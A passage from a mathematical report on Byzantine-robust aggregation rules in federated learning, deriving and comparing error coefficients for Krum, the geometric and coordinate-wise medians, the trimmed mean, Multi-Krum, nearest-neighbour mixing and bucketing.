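With n = 1,001 and f = 1, suppose 500 honest clients send 0, the other 500 send 1, and the attacker breaks the tie by sending 0. Krum outputs 0 and the honest mean is 0.5, so the error equals the honest standard deviation and their ratio is exactly 1. Adding another million honest clients, also evenly split, leaves the ratio at 1.

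Allouah and colleagues had already used a similar input in 2023. They split the honest clients as evenly as possible between −1 and 1, and all the Byzantine clients send 1. At n = 17 and f = 4, eleven clients send 1 and six send −1, which gives a ratio of 0.86. This lead of five is larger than the attackers need, since a lead of one would work just as well. For small f/n the difference hardly matters, because the ratio is close to 1 either way. For all n and f the ratio is at least 1/3, which is enough to prove that Krum's error is of order one. Bareilles and colleagues omit this result when they compare old and new bounds. They give f/(n − 2f) as the earlier lower bound for Krum, which makes the 2026 improvement look larger than it is.

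### Why Krum cannot compromise

Krum always outputs a vector that some client sent. When the honest clients' vectors form two clusters, their mean lies between the clusters, where there may be no vector to pick. Even a vector from the closer cluster then differs from the mean by an amount comparable to the standard deviation of the honest vectors.

Changing Krum's score would not bring κ* below 1.6 at n = 17 and f = 4, because that lower bound holds for any rule that outputs one of the received vectors. If a rule picks 1 from the nine 0s and eight 1s, and four of the clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, then the honest clients sent nine 0s and four 1s. The ratio is then 9/4, which is worse than the 1.6 for picking 0. An output of 0.5, which no client sent, would keep the ratio below 0.18 whichever four clients were Byzantine.

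In the input behind the floor of f/(n − 2f), thirteen of the seventeen clients agreed exactly, so every robust rule had to return their shared vector. Here no thirteen clients agree, so a rule can return a vector between the ones it received. Krum has extra error because it can return only one of the received vectors, and Multi-Krum loosens that restriction by averaging several of them.

Krum makes this error even without attackers, who only add control over which cluster it selects. If all seventeen clients are honest, Krum still outputs 0 when the mean is 8/17, and the ratio is 8/9. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, gives an example of the same problem in training. With imbalanced data and no Byzantine clients, Krum and the two medians always select a gradient that belongs to one of two classes, so the model never learns the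 others, even with unlimited data.

That control lasts throughout training. Take 1,000 honest clients and one attacker, and let the model be a single number θ. Half the honest clients have the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the other half have (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The average honest loss is lowest at 0.5. In every round the first group sends the gradient θ, the second sends θ − 1, and the attacker copies the first. Krum then outputs θ each time, and the model goes to 0. The attacker could instead move it to 1 by copying the second group. At 0, the square of the average honest gradient is 1/4, which equals G² in this example, and further training does not reduce it. Plain averaging under the same attack would end at 0.4995.

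The attacker could also switch sides from round to round. With a learning rate of 1, the model would then jump between 0 and 1 and never settle. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns of this kind of oscillation when honest updates form several clusters. In its experiments, a version of Krum called FullKrum averaged only 26–28 per cent accuracy across attacks, less than the coordinate-wise median. The low accuracy is consistent with the problem described here but may have other causes. The paper also warns that Krum may select an attacker at the geometric centre of scattered honest updates. Measured by κ, that attacker would do little harm, because the centre is close to the honest mean.

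Two equal clusters are an extreme case, and κ* describes only the worst case. When the thirteen honest clients sent −6 to 6 and the attackers sent 1000, the later version of Krum output the honest mean exactly. A server that knew its clients' updates formed a single tight group could expect less error from attackers tipping the choice between clusters than the worst case given by κ*.

### How far apart the bounds are

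| n | f | Floor for any rule | Krum, lower bound | Krum, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.125 | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.067 | 1.00 | 6.22 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.60 | 8.42 |
| 17 | 6 | 1.20 | 2.67 | 12.8 |
| 17 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 52.5 |

When attackers are rare, Krum's lower bound levels off near 1 and its upper bound near 5.83, while the floor goes to zero. As f/n approaches one half, both bounds and the floor grow in proportion to n/(n − 2f). Krum's error is therefore of a higher order than the floor only when f/n is small. At f = 8, Krum's lower bound equals the floor because both then use the same input, nine 0s and eight 1s.

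At n = 17 and f = 4, these bounds place κ* between 1.6 and 8.42, a factor of 5.3. As a distance, the worst error is between 1.26 and 2.90 honest standard deviations. Bareilles and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, and neither they nor anyone else appears to have narrowed the gap since.

Much of the slack is in the upper bound. For the nine 0s and eight 1s, the original proof bounds the ratio by 8.67, which is 5.4 times the true ratio of 1.6. The inequality with the two factors of 2 accounts for a factor of 3.8. It is exact only for a neighbour halfway between the output and the honest mean, and this input has none, since five of the nine honest neighbours are at the output and the other four are at 1, on the far side of the mean.

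Changing λ cannot remove this slack. The bound of 8.42 is exact only if all nine honest neighbours are at one point between the output and the honest mean, and the other four neighbours are at the output itself. But then nine clients would share the point in between and only four would share the output, so the point in between would have the lower score and Krum would pick it instead. The same argument applies whenever f is less than n/3.

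The lower bound is not exact either, because vectors with more than one coordinate allow a worse attack. Suppose each of the thirteen honest clients sends a vector with thirteen coordinates, with a 1 in a different position for each client and 0 everywhere else. The squared distance between any two of these vectors is 2, so each has a score of 12 × 2 = 24. The four Byzantine clients all send the same vector, with 0.35 in the first nine positions and −0.55 in the last four. Its squared distance to each of the first nine honest vectors is 2.61, so it is further from them than they are from one another. But the four Byzantine vectors are at distance zero from each other, so each has a score of only 9 × 2.61 = 23.5, and Krum picks one of them. The squared error is 2.24 and the honest variance is 0.92, so the ratio is 2.43.

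That narrows the range at n = 17 and f = 4 to between 2.43 and 8.42. It also shows that Krum can fail even when the honest clients don't form two clusters. In this input, no honest clients agree with one another, and Krum selects an attacker's vector because the attackers do.

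## The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median

Krum does badly on two clusters because it can return only a vector that some client sent. The geometric median can return any point, but on a line it does no better. In the earlier example of nine 0s and eight 1s, moving towards 0 from any point between 0 and 1 reduces the distance to each of the nine 0s and increases the distance to each of the eight 1s by the same amount, so the total distance is smallest at 0. The coordinate-wise median is also 0, the ninth of the seventeen numbers in order. If four of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, the squared error of both medians is 1.6 times the honest variance, the same as Krum's.

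For any odd n, this kind of input gives both medians the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues published for Krum, (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). With one attacker, this bound equals 1 however large n is, so both medians have an error of order one. Allouah and colleagues had already proved this in 2023 with a similar input.

The geometric median affects training in the same way as Krum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three clients, which send updated models instead of gradients. The two honest clients have the losses (w − σ)²/2 and (w + σ)²/2, so the average honest loss is lowest at 0. If training starts at σ and the attacker copies the first client, the geometric median is always σ, so the model never moves.

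### The published upper bound

Let D be the distance from the geometric median m to the honest mean, and let $a_i$ be the distance of honest vector i from that mean. The triangle inequality puts m at least $D-a_i$ away from honest vector i. It also puts m at least $b_j-D$ away from Byzantine vector j, where $b_j$ is that vector's distance from the honest mean. Adding these up over all n vectors gives

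$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|m-x_i\|\;\ge\;(n-2f)D-\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{j\notin S}b_j .$$

The total distance from the honest mean to all the vectors is $\sum a_i+\sum b_j$, and m minimises the total distance, so the left side cannot exceed this. The Byzantine distances $b_j$ cancel, which is why it doesn't matter how far away the attackers' vectors are. What remains is

$$D\;\le\;\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\,\bar a ,$$

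where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. Allouah and colleagues, who adapted this proof from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), then square both sides. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $\bar a^2$ is at most the honest variance $V_S$, and

$$\kappa^*(\mathrm{GM})\;\le\;4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2 .$$

The same bound holds for the coordinate-wise median, because the two medians are identical in one dimension and a coefficient proved in one dimension also holds for any rule that treats each coordinate separately.

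At n = 17 and f = 4, the geometric median's bound is 8.35, slightly below Krum's 8.67. But the geometric median's bound grows with the square of (n − f)/(n − 2f) and Krum's only with the first power, so the geometric median's bound is larger once f/n passes one quarter, and the gap widens quickly. At f = 8, the bounds are 324 for both medians and 54 for Krum. A reader of the paper's table would conclude that the medians degrade much faster than Krum as the number of attackers approaches half of the clients.

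These are only upper bounds, though, and Bareilles and colleagues list the κ* of both medians as open problems. There seems to be no sharper published bound on κ for either median. The short proofs below are unpublished and have not been refereed.

### The coordinate-wise median, exactly

If each client sends a single number and n is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 of the n numbers are at or above the median. At most f of those are Byzantine, so if the median lies a distance D above the honest mean, at least (n + 1)/2 − f honest numbers lie at least D above that mean. With n = 17 and f = 4, that is at least five of the thirteen honest numbers.

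Cantelli's inequality limits how many numbers can do this. In any list with variance V, the share that lies at least D above the mean is at most V/(V + D²). In the example, 5/13 is at most V/(V + D²), which rearranges to D² ≤ (8/5)V. The general version is

$$\frac{n-2f+1}{2(n-f)}\le\frac{V_S}{V_S+D^2}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{D^2}{V_S}\le\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}.$$

A median below the mean gives the same result by symmetry. The right side is exactly the lower bound from the two clusters, so the coefficient is settled for odd n, in any number of dimensions:

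$$\kappa^*(\text{coordinate-wise median})=\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}.$$

With no attackers, this is slightly less than 1, consistent with the known result that a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean.

For even n, κ* depends on which median the server uses, since any number between the two middle ones qualifies. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026), for example, uses the lower of the two. An even split between 0s and 1s then produces 0, and κ* is n/(n − 2f). Averaging the two middle numbers lowers κ* to (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), because an attacker then needs one cluster to outnumber the other by two to move the output all the way to it. At n = 18 and f = 4, κ* is 1.8 with the lower median and 1.33 with the average.

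### The geometric median in any number of dimensions

The squared factor is wrong on a line, where the geometric median is the ordinary median. It is also wrong for vectors with many coordinates, as you can see by considering the directions of the pulls as well as the distances.

At the geometric median, the pulls of all n vectors sum to zero. Let $c_i$ be the component of honest vector i's pull in the direction from the median to the honest mean. It equals 1 if the vector pulls straight toward the mean and −1 if it pulls straight away from it. (A vector at the median can have a pull of up to one unit, in whatever direction makes the sum zero.) The f Byzantine vectors can cancel at most f units, so the $c_i$ sum to at most f.

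An honest vector near the honest mean has to pull almost straight back. More precisely, $c_i\ge 1-2a_i^2/D^2$. If $a_i$ is at least D, the right side is −1 or less and the inequality says nothing. If $a_i$ is smaller than D, the pull makes an angle with the line to the mean whose sine is at most $a_i/D$, which is more than enough. Adding up over the honest vectors gives

$$(n-f)-\frac{2(n-f)V_S}{D^2}\le f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa^*(\mathrm{GM})\le\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}.$$

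The factor that bounded the distance in the published proof now bounds the squared distance. At n = 17 and f = 4, the coefficient on the squared distance falls from 8.35 to 2.89.

This argument treats each honest vector on its own and ignores the fact that together they have to average to the honest mean. Using that fact closes the remaining gap between 2.89 and 1.6. Let $r_i$ be the distance from honest vector i to the median. Measured along the line from the median to the honest mean, vector i lies $c_ir_i$ from the median, and these lengths average to D. The squares of the $r_i$ average to $V_S+D^2$. Writing C for the sum of the squares of the positive $c_i$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

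$$(n-f)^2D^2=\Big(\sum_{i\in S}c_ir_i\Big)^2\le C\,(n-f)\,(V_S+D^2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{D^2}{V_S}\le\frac{C}{n-f-C}.$$

It remains to limit C. Suppose that k of the honest components are positive. None exceeds 1, so their sum is at most k. The other n − f − k components are no lower than −1, and the total is at most f, so the positive ones add up to at most n − k. C is therefore no larger than the smaller of k and n − k, which for odd n is at most (n − 1)/2. Substituting this gives

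$$\kappa^*(\mathrm{GM})=\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}\qquad\text{for odd } n,$$

since the two clusters again supply the matching lower bound. For n = 17 and f = 4, C is at most 8 and the coefficient is 8/(13 − 8), or exactly 1.6.

For even n, C can be n/2 and the coefficient is n/(n − 2f). Averaging tied solutions doesn't lower this coefficient when vectors have two or more coordinates, because there may be no tie. Suppose half the clients send exactly 0 and the other half send vectors scattered slightly around a distant point. The unit vectors from 0 toward the second half point in slightly different directions, so their sum is shorter than n/2 and the geometric median is exactly 0.

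The published proof loosens its bound most when it replaces the average honest distance with the standard deviation. Suppose that n = 1,001 and f = 500, and that 500 honest clients send 1 while the other honest client and all the attackers send 0. Nearly all the honest vectors are then at one point, so the honest standard deviation is about eleven times the average honest distance. The published bound is just over a million, whereas κ* is 500.

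Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, had found a similar improvement from using angles, with another measure of spread. If all but a fraction α of the vectors are within a distance r of a point z, his lemma bounds the distance from z to the geometric median. In a general Banach space, which has lengths but not necessarily angles, the bound is 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times r. In Euclidean space, where the proof can use angles, the factor falls to (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α). At α = 4/17 the two factors are 2.89 and 1.05. The lemma doesn't give a good bound on κ*, because r has to cover the most distant honest vector.

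*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) still uses the weaker argument to bound the distance between the geometric median and the centre of the smallest ball that contains the honest vectors. Its bound is 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the ball's radius, or 2.89 radii in the running example. Minsker's lemma holds for any point z, including the centre of that ball, so it lowers the bound to 1.05 radii.

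### Krum's coefficient is the larger one

Krum's κ* is not known exactly, but it is always larger than either median's if there is at least one attacker and the vectors have enough coordinates. For example, let n = 17 and f = 8, so that just under half the clients are malicious, and place the nine honest vectors so that the squared distance between any two of them is 2. Under the later version of Krum, each neighbourhood holds nine vectors including the vector itself, so each honest vector scores 8 × 2 = 16.

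The eight Byzantine clients all send the same vector. Its neighbourhood contains the eight copies and one honest vector, so Krum picks it as long as its squared distance to that honest vector is below 16. The attackers can therefore place their vector almost 4 units beyond the honest one, directly away from the honest mean. The honest vector is 0.94 from the mean, and the honest variance is 0.89, so the ratio approaches 4.94²/0.89, or 27.5. For both medians, κ* is 8.

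The attack works for every f. A Byzantine vector then has n − 2f honest neighbours, and its score stays below the honest ones as long as its squared distance to their centre is less than (n − 1)/(n − 2f). The attackers place it on the far side of that centre from the honest mean, so its distance from the mean is greater still. The honest variance is (n − f − 1)/(n − f). It follows that

$$\kappa^*(\text{Krum})\;>\;\frac{n-1}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-f-1}\;>\;\frac{n}{n-2f},$$

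and n/(n − 2f) is at least as large as the coefficient of either median, for odd and even n alike. The input needs n − f − 1 coordinates, which is no restriction for a neural network.

With n = 17, the figures are as follows.

| f | Floor for any rule | Both medians, exact | Both medians, 2023 bound | Krum, proved range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 1.28 to 6.22 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.60 | 8.35 | 2.49 to 8.42 |
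| 6 | 1.20 | 2.67 | 19.4 | 4.93 to 12.8 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 324 | 27.4 to 52.5 |

The apparent weakness of the medians when nearly half the clients are malicious is therefore an artefact of the proof. All three rules have coefficients of order n/(n − 2f), whether malicious clients are rare or close to half of the total, and the medians have the smaller constant. Allouah and colleagues claim the right order only when the malicious fraction is not close to one half, so their theorems are correct, but readers are likely to draw the wrong comparison from the table.

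Other tables also differ on whether Krum or the geometric median has the smaller error. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* measured error against the largest distance between two honest vectors, and its coefficient for the geometric median was never above Krum's. At n = 17 and f = 8, it lists 3.18 for the geometric median and 4 for Krum. Dong and colleagues measure error against the largest distance between an honest vector and the mean, and their bound for the geometric median is again worse than their bound for Krum when the malicious fraction is near one half. Minsker's lemma uses the same measure of spread, and his factor for Euclidean space removes the disadvantage.

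The smaller coefficient also improves the training guarantees. At n = 17 and f = 4, the condition κB² < 1 now allows B² up to 0.62 for the geometric median, instead of 0.12. When the spread has a fixed bound G², the bound on the average squared gradient after many rounds falls from 8.35G² to 1.6G².

A larger κ* does not mean that Krum loses on every input. It beat both medians on the line when the attackers sent 1000.

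The two medians also differ in which inputs produce their worst ratios. For odd n, the geometric median reaches its worst ratio only if the honest vectors occupy just two points. The coordinate-wise median needs the honest vectors to take just two values in each coordinate, and the clients whose value it rejects can differ between coordinates. For example, suppose thirteen honest clients each send a vector of thirteen coordinates, with 0 in five consecutive positions and 1 in the other eight. Each client's run of 0s starts one position after the previous client's and wraps round at the end. Four Byzantine clients send only 0s. Every coordinate then contains nine 0s and eight 1s, so the coordinate-wise median is 0 everywhere and its ratio is 1.6, even though no two honest vectors are equal. The geometric median of the same seventeen vectors has a ratio of 0.10.

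Neither coefficient depends on the number of coordinates, d, partly because κ is defined with squared distances, which add up across coordinates. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances instead, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median is √d times its bound for the geometric median.

### When the geometric median is only approximate

A server can compute a coordinate-wise median exactly by sorting numbers, but it can only approximate the geometric median by iteration. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* notes that one such method requires computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a d × d matrix at every step. For a model with a million parameters, that matrix has 10¹² entries. The paper's experiments use the approximation by Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui instead.

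Suppose that the server stops at a point whose total distance to the received vectors exceeds the minimum by at most ε. The triangle-inequality proof still works, with ε added to one side, and gives

$$D\le\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\sqrt{V_S}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n-2f}.$$

At n = 17 and f = 4 the extra error is at most ε/9, but at f = 8 it can be as large as ε. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) gives a squared version of this bound, in which the extra term is 2ε²/(n − 2f)² and the main term doubles. The doubling comes from squaring a sum of two terms, not from a larger error.

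The extra error from approximating the median does not shrink with the honest variance. If all honest clients send the same vector, an approximate median can miss it slightly, and then no finite κ applies. A tiny fixed ε is harmless in practice, but a relative tolerance is not, because the attackers can inflate the total distance. Suppose thirteen clients send 0, four send 10⁶, and the server accepts any point whose total distance is within one part in a million of the minimum. The minimum is 4 × 10⁶, so the server can accept an excess of 4, which lets the output move to 0.44. If the attackers send 10⁹ instead, the same tolerance lets the output move to 444.

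A safer stopping rule uses the net pull, which is the length of the sum of the unit vectors pointing from the current point towards the received vectors. The server can compute it without knowing which clients are honest. If the net pull is at most δ, the honest components $c_i$ add up to at most f + δ instead of f, and the rest of the exact proof still holds with a slightly larger C. With n = 17, f = 4 and δ = 0.1, C is at most 8.1 and κ is at most 8.1/4.9, or about 1.65. The server should also test each received vector as a candidate, allowing one unit of pull for each received vector at that point. Otherwise, if many clients send the same vector, the iteration can approach it indefinitely without the net pull becoming small.

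The smoothed algorithm of Pillutla and colleagues avoids division by zero by treating any distance below a small threshold ν as equal to ν. Repeating the proof with this change shows that the squared error at the smoothed minimum is at most κ*(V_S + ν²), where κ* is the coefficient of the exact geometric median and V_S is the honest variance. Smoothing therefore raises the bound only as much as adding ν² to the honest variance would, so a threshold well below the honest standard deviation has little effect.

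### The price of withstanding any minority

Both medians reach the floor of f/(n − 2f) at n = 17 and f = 8, so no rule can do better there. At f = 4 their coefficient is 1.6, while the floor is 0.44. They miss the floor because they withstand eight attackers whether or not the server expects that many, so they are subject to the higher floor that Chen, Zhang and Huang proved for servers that set f too high. Setting the server's f to its maximum of (n − 1)/2 in the formula for that higher floor gives exactly the medians' coefficient. So for odd n, no rule that withstands every minority of attackers has a smaller κ* than the medians, whatever the true number of attackers.

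Any rule with that protection has an order-one error, however it chooses the centre. To do better when attackers are rare, a rule has to give up its guarantee against larger numbers of them, which requires the server to choose f in advance.

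## Rules whose error falls in proportion to f/n

Once the server has chosen f, it can average all but about f of the vectors it receives. The trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all do this, so their worst-case error goes to zero as the fraction of attackers approaches zero.

Suppose a rule outputs the average of a group M of n − f vectors. The honest group S has the same size, so each group contains at most f clients that the other lacks. When we subtract one average from the other, the clients in both groups cancel:

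$$\bar x_M-\bar x_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Big(\sum_{i\in M\setminus S}(x_i-\bar x_S)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus M}(x_i-\bar x_S)\Big).$$

With n = 17 and f = 4, both groups have 13 members and share at least nine, so each sum has at most four terms.

The squared length of a sum of f vectors is at most f times the sum of their squared lengths. The squared distances of all honest vectors from their mean add up to $(n-f)V_S$, so the honest vectors missing from M shift the average by a squared distance of at most $\frac{f}{n-f}V_S$. The Byzantine vectors in M cause a shift of the same order as long as their squared distances from the honest mean add up to no more than a fixed multiple of $(n-f)V_S$. This allows a Byzantine vector to be quite far away. For example, among 1,001 clients, one Byzantine vector 30 standard deviations from the honest mean moves an average of 1,000 vectors by only 0.03 standard deviations.

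### The trimmed mean is exactly optimal

Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean has

$$\kappa\le\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2},$$

which is 3.85 at n = 17 and f = 4. As with the coordinate-wise median, it is enough to consider single numbers. The trimmed mean keeps n − 2f numbers, of which at most f are Byzantine, and it removes at most 2f honest ones. Up to 3f terms therefore remain after the cancellation. If a Byzantine number survives, the rule must have trimmed honest numbers on both sides of it, and one of these is at least as far from the honest mean. The proof pairs each surviving Byzantine number with a different trimmed honest number in this way. The squared terms then add up to at most twice the honest total, and multiplying by 3f and dividing by (n − 2f)² gives the bound.

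This bound is far from exact. Bareilles and colleagues left the trimmed mean's κ* open, but a short argument determines it. That argument and the other results below that have no named source were worked out for this report, and no referee has checked them.

Raising an input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the f attackers raise the output most by sending huge numbers. The rule then removes those f numbers and the f smallest honest numbers, and averages the n − 2f largest honest numbers. No attack can push the output above that average or, by symmetry, below the average of the n − 2f smallest honest numbers.

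Suppose the n − 2f largest honest numbers average D above the honest mean. The other f honest numbers must balance them, so they average (n − 2f)D/f below it. The honest variance is then at least

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\left((n-2f)D^2+f\cdot\frac{(n-2f)^2D^2}{f^2}\right)=\frac{n-2f}{f}\,D^2 .$$

The squared error is therefore at most f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. No robust rule can do better than that, so

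$$\kappa^*(\text{trimmed mean})=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

At n = 17 and f = 4, the trimmed mean's κ* is 0.44, while the published bound is 3.85. At f = 8, κ* is 8 and the published bound is 432. The trimmed mean's κ* is thus never larger than Krum's, which could not be determined from the published bounds for f ≥ 3.

The argument also works when the server trims f numbers at each end but only b clients are Byzantine. The trimmed mean then has a κ* of f/(n − b − f), which is again the lowest any rule can have. Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that lower bound. For b = 0, the formula agrees with a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues, which Chen, Zhang and Huang cite. To show that some rule matches the bound up to a constant factor for every b, they combined Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing and obtained a coefficient of 84f/(n − b − f), which is 84 times the trimmed mean's exact coefficient. They did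 not use the trimmed mean because the coefficient published for it grows too fast as f/n approaches one half.

For training, the exact value closes most of the gap between what robust gradient descent guarantees and what is possible. When the spread of honest gradients can grow with the gradient itself, the guarantee requires κB² < 1. With κ = f/(n − 2f), this condition becomes

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

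which is the breakdown point that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved for all algorithms. Below it, the average squared gradient after many rounds is at most $\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}G^2$, four times their lower bound.

### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum with m = n − f averages the 13 lowest-scoring vectors out of 17. In June 2025, Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, could still write that nobody had proved any κ for it. Bareilles and colleagues supplied the first proof in 2026:

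$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

As f/n goes to zero, the first square root tends to 1 and the other two terms tend to 0, so the bound tends to 1. With one attacker among 1,001 clients, it is 1.09. The paper also proves the bound that holds for Krum, 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is the smaller of the two when f is close to n/2.

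The same paper's lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) for n > 3f, which is only 0.004 in that case. The bound comes from inputs like the following one, with n = 17 and f = 4. Four honest clients send −1, nine send 0, and the attackers send a number just below 1. Each 0 has the other 0s and the attackers' numbers as its nearest neighbours, so its score is about 4. The attackers' numbers score just under 9 and the −1s score 9. Multi-Krum therefore keeps the nine 0s and the four attackers' numbers, and outputs about 4/13. The honest mean is −4/13 and the honest variance is 36/169, so the ratio of squared error to variance approaches 64/36, or 1.78.

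The two bounds don't determine whether Multi-Krum's error is of order one, like Krum's, or of order f/n. No later paper appears to have settled this, but two lemmas from the 2026 proof are enough to settle it.

The published proof splits the error into the contributions of the honest and the Byzantine clients that Multi-Krum selects. It allows the selected honest vectors to all deviate from the honest mean in the same direction. But the deviations of all honest vectors add up to zero, so the sum over the selected ones is minus the sum over the omitted ones, of which there are at most $f$. As shown above, leaving these out shifts the average by a squared distance of at most $\frac{f}{n-f}V_S$.

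That leaves the selected Byzantine vectors. As with Krum, the average score of the selected clients is at most $2V_S$ when each score is divided by n − f. The scores of the selected Byzantine clients therefore add up to at most $2(n-f)V_S$. The second lemma limits how far any vector can be from the honest mean, given its score. For any λ > 0,

$$\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big((1+\lambda)\,\bar s(i)+\big(1+\tfrac1\lambda\big)V_S\Big).$$

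Adding this up over at most f clients and choosing the best λ gives

$$\sum_{i\in M\setminus S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f\Big)^2V_S .$$

The squared shift is at most f/(n − f)² times this sum. Adding the two shifts as distances and then squaring gives

$$\kappa^*(\text{Multi-Krum})\le\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt2+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}\right)^2\le\frac{8f}{n-2f}.$$

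The last step holds because the numbers under the second and third square roots add up to 1, so the roots add up to at most √2. Multi-Krum's error is therefore of order f/n. When n > 3f, its κ* is between four and eight times the floor. At n = 17 and f = 4, the upper bound falls from 5.35 to 3.49, and with one attacker among 1,001 clients it falls from 1.09 to 0.006.

This depends on m being close to n − f. Suppose the server averages only the 500 lowest-scoring of 1,001 clients. If the honest clients split evenly between 0 and 1 and one attacker sends 0, the output is 0 and the ratio is 1, as for Krum. The version with m = n − f − 2 leaves out two more clients than necessary, but its order is still f/n because it omits at most f + 2 honest clients.

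### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a step that the server can run before any robust rule. It replaces each vector $x_i$ with the average $y_i$ of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including $x_i$ itself, and then applies the rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The step's running time scales as Krum's does.

Mixing reduces the error on the earlier input of nine 0s and eight 1s, where four of the 0s are Byzantine. Each 0 has nine 0s and four 1s among its thirteen nearest vectors, so mixing replaces it with their average, 4/13. Each 1 has eight 1s and five 0s, so it becomes 8/13. Krum and both medians then output 4/13 instead of 0. The honest mean is 8/13, so the ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.4. With one attacker among 1,001 clients, mixing moves the 0s to 0.499 and the 1s to 0.5, and the ratio falls from 1 to four millionths.

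If the original rule has coefficient κ, the rule with mixing has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

The proof starts with one honest client i. Its neighbourhood differs from the honest group by at most f clients each way, and the Byzantine vectors it includes are no further from $x_i$ than the honest ones it leaves out. This leaves at most 2f terms, whose squared distances from $x_i$ add up to at most twice the honest total. Therefore

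$$\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_j-x_i\|^2 .$$

The last factor averages $2V_S$ over all honest $i$, as in the proof for Krum. The average squared distance between the mixed honest vectors and the honest mean is therefore at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}V_S$.

That average squared distance equals the variance of the mixed vectors around their own mean plus the squared distance between that mean and the original one. Mixing can shift the mean because honest clients may average in Byzantine vectors. The rule's squared error, measured from the new mean, is at most κ times the variance. Combining this error with the shift in the mean, using Young's inequality with weight 1/κ, shows that the squared error measured from the original mean is at most κ + 1 times the average squared distance.

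When κ is of order one, the new coefficient is of order f/n, but the constant is large. The factor 8f/(n − f) is below 1 only when fewer than one client in nine is Byzantine. At n = 17 and f = 4 it is 2.46, so the proof does not guarantee that mixing brings the honest vectors closer together.

Mixing also has a cost that no choice of rule can remove. Take the input that gave Multi-Krum its lower bound, with four honest −1s, nine honest 0s and four Byzantine numbers just below 1. The 0s and the attackers' numbers all have the same thirteen nearest vectors, namely one another, so mixing turns all thirteen into about 4/13. Once n − f clients agree exactly, every robust rule has to output their common value. The ratio is again 1.78, and for general n and f the same input gives

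$$\kappa^*(\text{any robust rule after mixing})\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f}.$$

Without mixing, the trimmed mean has a quarter of this coefficient. Substituting its exact κ into the mixing bound gives 8f/(n − 2f), so mixing makes its worst case four to eight times larger. Allouah and colleagues found no theoretical benefit from mixing before the trimmed mean, although accuracy improved in their experiments. They suggested that an average-case analysis might explain this improvement. A worst-case analysis cannot explain it because the trimmed mean already reaches the lower bound.

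Both effects appear in the example of seventeen numbers on a line. When the honest clients send −6 to 6 and the attackers send 1000, mixing turns all thirteen honest numbers into 0, and the median improves from 2 to 0. If the attackers send 6 instead, mixing turns nine of the seventeen numbers into 3.23, and the median worsens from 2 to 3.23.

### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the vectors more alike by averaging them in random groups. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), the server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of s, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. For example, 1,000 clients in groups of 200 give five averages, and a single Byzantine client corrupts one of them. An average of 200 randomly chosen honest vectors has an expected squared distance from the honest mean of about 1/250 of the honest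 variance, so even Krum, which outputs one of the averages, can have a small error.

This reaches order f/n by a different route, because the rule only has to average enough of the vectors at random, rather than most of them. Larger groups reduce the spread further, but they also raise the share of averages that include a Byzantine client's vector. In the worst case each Byzantine client lands in a different group, and this share is s times the share of Byzantine clients, where s is the group size. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set s to the largest Byzantine share the rule can withstand divided by the actual share, rounded down. With s proportional to n/f, the expected squared error is of order f/n.

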